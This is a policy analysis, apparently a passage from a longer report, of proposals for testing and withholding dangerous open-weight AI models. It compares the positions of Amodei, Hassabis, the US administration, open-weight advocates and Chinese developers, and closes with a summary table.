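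Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty developers, it would be 88%.

An agreement helps even if only some developers join. If five of the ten let a joint body decide and it decides correctly, only the other five can still make the mistake alone, and the chance that at least one does falls to 41%. If all ten agreed to publish only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would be about 1 in 7,000. That figure is far too low, because developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A joint body would do better to look for testers who use different methods than to count votes from ten companies that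 use the same one.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or treat others' inaction as a reason to doubt their own judgement. A developer about to publish the first model of its kind could do both without signing anything. It could ask the others why they have held back. Some will have commercial reasons, which it can ignore, but one may have found a danger that the developer missed.

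### What a few months are worth

If the members of an agreement could publish a dangerous model in January but withhold it, and the first developer outside the agreement publishes one in June, the agreement has delayed the release of such a model by five months. It causes no delay if the outsider is also ready to publish in January.

Five months can help a lot in defending against hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere have similar tools. Defenders can run the same kind of model that attackers will use, so they tend to find the flaws that attackers would have found. Partial progress also helps, because each company that installs a repair is safer even if others don't.

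Once a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. A browser updates itself in days, while a hospital scanner may run the same old software for ten years. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades, and no model can repair a device whose owner won't let anyone touch it. The first months of a delay are therefore probably the most useful, and after that it matters more whether somebody pays for the slower repairs.

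In biology, defenders don't know which pathogen someone might build, so they can't make a vaccine for it in advance. The first COVID vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people had already died. Some defences work against almost any pathogen, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, filtering the air in buildings and stockpiling good masks. These need laws, factories and building work, and five months might be only enough time to draft the laws.

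An agreement on biology would therefore have to last for years to be worth much, so almost every capable developer would have to join. But if filtering works on the most capable models, developers would have to give up only the dangerous virology, which few customers would miss. An agreement on hacking would require them to give up one of the main things people want from a model, so a lasting ban would be expensive and probably wouldn't hold.

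The agreement needs different terms for hacking and biology. For hacking, developers could agree to hold a model back for a fixed number of months while defenders use it. For biology, they could agree on a threshold with no end date and focus on making models that stay below it.

### When the threshold protects closed developers

Closed developers gain commercially from any rule that stops rivals from giving away what they sell. Suppose three of them set a threshold for hacking ability at a level their own models passed six months ago. They add filters and keep selling, while open developers, who can't rely on filters, have to withhold their models. The rule would remove the cheapest competition even if every company ran its tests honestly and sincerely worried about hacking.

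Some of this inequality is justified, because a published model is harder to control than a hosted one. But a rule written by the companies that profit from it would confirm Howard's fear of concentrated power.

The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse. If any member can block a release, the most pessimistic member decides, and useful models are withheld too often. With ten members and a 10% chance that each wrongly sees danger in a safe model, at least one would block it 65% of the time. A member that profits from blocking will see danger more often. So competitors shouldn't have a veto, or any vote on a particular model. They also have a legal reason to stay out of these decisions, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to keep products off the market.

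Anthropic, which sells closed models, recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It also wants these third parties to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Those protections are sensible, but how well they work depends heavily on who appoints the third parties. Open developers and the people who use their models should have a say in those appointments and in where the threshold is set.

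The threshold should also restrict closed developers. A hosted model above it would need safeguards that outside testers had failed to break, and weights that were hard to steal. If it lacked either, its developer would have to withdraw it. Closed developers sometimes accept such restrictions. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic can end that pause whenever it likes, whereas an open developer bound by an agreement would have to wait for someone else's decision.

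The condition for withholding a model should name a particular harm, because one based only on general ability or training compute will also cover harmless models. A hacking threshold should also expire unless the testers renew it, because defences improve and a model that was dangerous one year may not be the next.

The easiest way to abuse the review is to delay it, because a review that never ends blocks a release as well as a refusal does. The testers should therefore have a deadline, perhaps six weeks, and should have to give written reasons if they object. For most models, it would be fair to let the developer publish automatically when the deadline passes. But for a model that may help someone make a pathogen, a late report would then lead to an irreversible release, so the developer should instead get a quick appeal to a different set of testers. The closed companies should pay for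 the appeal, since they gain from the wait.

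## Proposals to test every highly capable model, open or closed

In July 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis both called for outsiders to test highly capable models, including open ones, before release. Amodei wants a federal agency in charge, while Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body. For a developer that publishes weights, the important details are which models the testers would examine and what would happen to one that failed.

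### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his statement on 27 July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that such a ban would not stop criminals from using the models, since they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses, and would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

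His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression at home. This has little to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives directly to the army. He therefore wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

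Amodei proposes mandatory testing to address a separate danger. People may misuse capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they don't do what their makers intended. Every sufficiently capable model would go through tests for these risks before release, while weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks this idea is "close to a consensus", and points to the Trump administration's recent steps and to proposals from industry.

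He doesn't say in the statement what should happen to a model that fails. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Amodei agrees with much of the July letter in favour of open weights, including its points about wider access and customers' control. He rejects two claims he finds in it, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into use.

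The word "necessarily" may make the disagreement look larger than it is. The signatories want defenders to have tools comparable to the attackers', and someone can want that without believing that defenders always gain more than attackers. The signatories made no argument about biology, so they haven't answered Amodei's strongest example.

He wants rigorous testing to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population, so two people could accept the same test result and still disagree about which side gains more. Testing is most useful when it shows that a model gives a would-be poisoner no useful help, because then nobody has to settle the argument about defenders before publishing the model.

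### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would start more gently. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a US body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers pay for their own regulation under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body.

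The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis says this could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and he would exempt all non-frontier models.

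That exemption could let through the models that make people worry about open weights. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly as AI improves. Suppose it reviews models that score above 60, and in January it finds that a closed model scoring 62 could help a novice make a pathogen. The company releases the model behind strong filters. By July, models have improved and the body has raised the bar to 75. An open model that scores 65 now needs no review, although it is more capable than the January model and its users can remove any filters. The body could avoid this gap by letting the general bar rise while still reviewing any model at least as capable as one that had needed strong safeguards. The Seoul commitments have a similar gap.

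The mandatory stage would also constrain American developers more than Chinese ones. An American developer would have to pass the review or keep its weights private. A Chinese developer that failed could still publish its weights on a server outside the United States. American companies would then have to avoid the model, while any criminal could download it. Amodei himself raises this objection to banning Chinese models, and it applies equally to a rule about market access.

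Thirty days is a short time to test an open model properly. The testers would first have to train a dangerous copy, and a trial with novices in a real laboratory would take longer than thirty days. Hassabis also expects developers to help fix critical weaknesses discovered after release. Open developers can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone use it.

Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. If only closed developers slowed down, defenders could get less warning. For example, if open models trail by five months and closed developers stop for three months while open developers continue, the gap could shrink to two months. Open developers might also slow down if they depend on distilling closed models, but nobody knows by how much. A slowdown meant to give defenders time would therefore have to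 include the leading open developers.

Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, among those who praised the plan. Clark saw it as a sign of an emerging industry consensus on testing by third parties with some link to a regulator, and called Anthropic's similar proposals somewhat tougher. This supports Amodei's claim about a consensus, but mostly among companies that keep their best models closed. A review might delay their releases by a month, but it could prevent an open developer from releasing its model at all. Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

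### A scheme with more than two outcomes

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes several levels of access, so that a model that fails a test doesn't have to stay completely private. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. A model that couldn't safely be released at all would stay private.

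The scheme borrows from medicine, where UK Biobank gives only approved researchers access to volunteers' health and genetic data and requires them to keep it secure. But a leak of medical records seriously harms the privacy of the people in them, while a leak of the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen may put anyone in the world at risk. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within weeks of its restricted release, so verified downloads seem suitable only for models whose leak would be tolerable, and a sandbox is safer for the rest.

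The researchers want developers to show that a model is safe to release before releasing it. They recommend the safety case, a method that the UK AI Security Institute has developed for AI. A developer makes a precise claim, gives evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. It might claim that a retrained copy of its model can't guide a novice through growing a certain virus. The evidence would be the results of trying to make the model do so, and the developer would have to explain why a real attacker was unlikely to do better.

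Government safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in areas such as chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has a scientific board that reviews new chemistry, and the researchers suggest that the institutes set up a similar board. Formal international standards could follow, but they take too long to be the starting point.

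The scheme doesn't give any one body the final decision. It assigns work to developers, institutes and governments, and expresses hope for international agreement on the limits. This is understandable in an early proposal, but a developer and an institute could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Without a rule for such disagreements, the developer would decide, since it has the weights.

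### How supporters of open weights respond to testing

Some supporters of open weights accept outside tests, and a few would let the result stop a release. Ben Brooks would require such tests if necessary, Dries Buytaert would let a government block a sufficiently dangerous release, and Salvatore Sanfilippo wants a joint international body. A company can also sign the July letter and support testing. Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis leads, signed it, as did OpenAI and Microsoft, whose heads praised his plan.

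Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, took a position close to Amodei's, at least in form. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a report that the company's representative asked at a meeting on 9 June for open models to be exempt according to their capabilities. Such an exemption would end once a model became capable enough. Reflection hadn't yet launched a public model, so the rule would probably not have burdened it at the time.

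*Beyond the Binary* cites a report that Mistral would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed the risks. The code recommends technical safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face compares weights to steel and would test the products people build with a model instead of the model itself. A regulator could then catch a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. But someone who uses a model at home to plan an attack has no product to submit, so the only practical time to test for that use is before the developer publishes the weights. Mozilla's position is harder to classify because the signatories of its joint statement disagreed on how to release models.

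Nvidia has focused on opposing restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter, whose signatories neither endorse nor reject testing before release. Jeremy Howard goes further and opposes any licensing of models.

Nathan Lambert agrees with Amodei on several points. In April, he asked for independent measurement and was willing to consider regulating one dangerous ability. In July, he argued that an American ban would do little for safety, since a criminal could easily use a model that was still legal in China. Amodei says much the same about a ban on American businesses. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and Amodei thinks testing has to be global to work.

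Lambert nevertheless distrusts Anthropic. He thinks its campaign against distillation is an attempt to get the government to protect its business. He argues that its demands would amount to banning nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, which would destroy the companies that build on those models. Two weeks later, Amodei denied wanting a ban. Still, his proposals on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train good models, and those laboratories publish most of the best open ones. An open developer could accept mandatory testing and reject his other proposals.

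Lambert also wants the same reasoning applied to closed companies. He points out that outsiders got into Claude Mythos when only a small group was supposed to have access. He argues that if a company believes a model has a dangerous ability, it shouldn't offer that model through a service that customers can query directly. This is a fair demand, although a company can at least shut down a service if outsiders get in.

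### What the US government did

Lambert predicted on 12 July that within six months the United States would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He had reason to worry because the government had just taken unusually forceful action against two closed models.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a secret benchmark for hacking ability. It explicitly rejected compulsory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*.

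The following week, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline for nearly three weeks. The order could take the models offline only because Anthropic hosted them.

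On 4 August, officials showed companies a framework for carrying out the June order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and record who used it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives thought skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

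The Washington Examiner piece defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so identical treatment would create paperwork without equal protection. Before release, both are files on the developer's own machines, and a government can test either. They do differ after release, but that is a reason to test the open model more carefully.

The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told industry they might extend the framework to open models. A week later, a White House official told WIRED that this would probably happen within months, once open models matched Anthropic's Mythos-level models and GPT-5.6. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, summarising WIRED's report in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), adds that the framework was still voluntary.

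Some officials worried about a double standard. If the government approves only closed models, businesses may hesitate to use open ones, even when these are cheaper. An exemption that open developers wanted could therefore lose them customers, which gives them a commercial reason to ask for tests. But the officials also knew that a delay of up to 30 days could hold back the technology.

Open developers had trouble preparing for the review because the government kept the framework secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Officials could publish the threshold so that developers can plan around it, while keeping the exact questions secret so that developers can't train their models to do well on them.

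Congress also had the option of passing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian control (Nolan, 2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, said this work belongs in an agency whose decisions people can see and question.

In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*), which suggests that lawmakers had not removed that access by then.

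Lambert's prediction hadn't come true by early December, with about five weeks of his six months left. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which is more capable than the models he named as the likely limit, and Meta had published Muse Spark Open. He had hoped that an American company would release a strong open model, because this would make openness look less like a purely Chinese project. Meta did so in October, but the government had exempted American open models two months earlier, so the release can't explain the exemption. His warning may have done some good, since supporters of open weights organised soon after it. The administration may also never have intended a ban.

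### What Chinese developers and authorities accept

The American framework would have had little effect on the leading open models even if it had included them, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's favor. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the models from Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The administration had considered other tools, such as making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches or cutting off access through a trade blacklist. These would affect Americans who use the models but wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories from publishing them.

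That requires the laboratory or its own government to accept a limit. Some Chinese developers have begun to do so. DeepSeek's new policy contains red lines, as does the guidance that Z.ai's staff helped write. In both cases the developer judges its own model, as Meta does under its framework, so these developers are no further than Meta from accepting an outside decision.

The Chinese government's position is less clear. *Beyond the Binary* describes the country's 2023 rules for generative AI, which apply to open and closed models but mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. The paper also mentions doubts about whether the government will keep tolerating open releases, since it might prefer to keep strategically valuable models at home. Dangerous models might then stay private for reasons unrelated to the danger, but other countries couldn't count on this, because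 the government could reverse the policy as soon as openness served its interests again.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why China would pay attention to an American standards body. The best reason would be that the body was preventing something China also fears. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. This is plausible, since a pandemic that began with an American open model would kill people in China as well as in the United States. Similar cooperation on hacking seems less likely, because the two governments hack each other.

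Amodei's wish to deny China powerful chips could make cooperation harder, but rivals have cooperated despite export restrictions before. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and both countries still joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret biological weapons programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors to detect it.

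An agreement about publishing weights would be easier to check in one respect, because a developer can't publish a model secretly. Everyone would know about a violation within hours, but by then people would also have copies, so the countries would need to test models before release and not just watch for violations.

Some of that testing can start without a treaty. If Chinese developers keep offering models as hosted services before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, foreign institutes can at least measure what the hosted version does. The developer, or an institute it trusts with the weights, most likely a Chinese one, would have to do the worst-case testing.

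### How much of a consensus there is

Amodei is right that many people now accept tests for the most capable models, but they agree much less about what should happen afterwards. Hassabis would wait before making the results binding, the US administration rejects compulsory licensing, and developers with their own thresholds make the final decision.

The baseline is another source of disagreement, though few of the July proposals discuss it. Two bodies could both support mandatory safety testing but disagree on whether to use a fixed threshold or judge marginal risk.

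| Party | Should developers withhold some models? | Who tests? | Compared with what? | Does the result bind? | Closed models too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes, if tests show serious danger | A federal agency | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis | Yes, once the review is mandatory | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies | Benchmarks that change as AI improves | Not at first | Yes |
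| *Beyond the Binary* | Yes | Developers, using methods led by safety institutes | Safety thresholds that nobody has yet set | It should, but no one body decides | Yes |
| US administration, August 2026 | No limit on open models | Federal officials | A secret hacking benchmark | No | Only closed models |
| Signatories of the July letter | Not stated | Not stated | "Real and demonstrated harms" | They oppose "premature restrictions" | Not stated |
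| Lambert | Possibly | Independent researchers | Closed models' abilities | Only a global limit would work | Yes |
| Brooks | Yes, on confident evidence | Outside evaluators | The risk left after less burdensome measures | Yes, if the evidence is strong enough | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | DeepSeek | Its red lines, after a comparison with other models | Only on DeepSeek, by its own choice | Not stated |
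| Tse and colleagues (Concordia AI and Z.ai) | Yes, past a red line | Developers, with outside audits for the most capable models | Red lines and the closed frontier | No, it is guidance | The guidance is for open models |
| Howard | No | Nobody | Nothing | No | He opposes licences for both |
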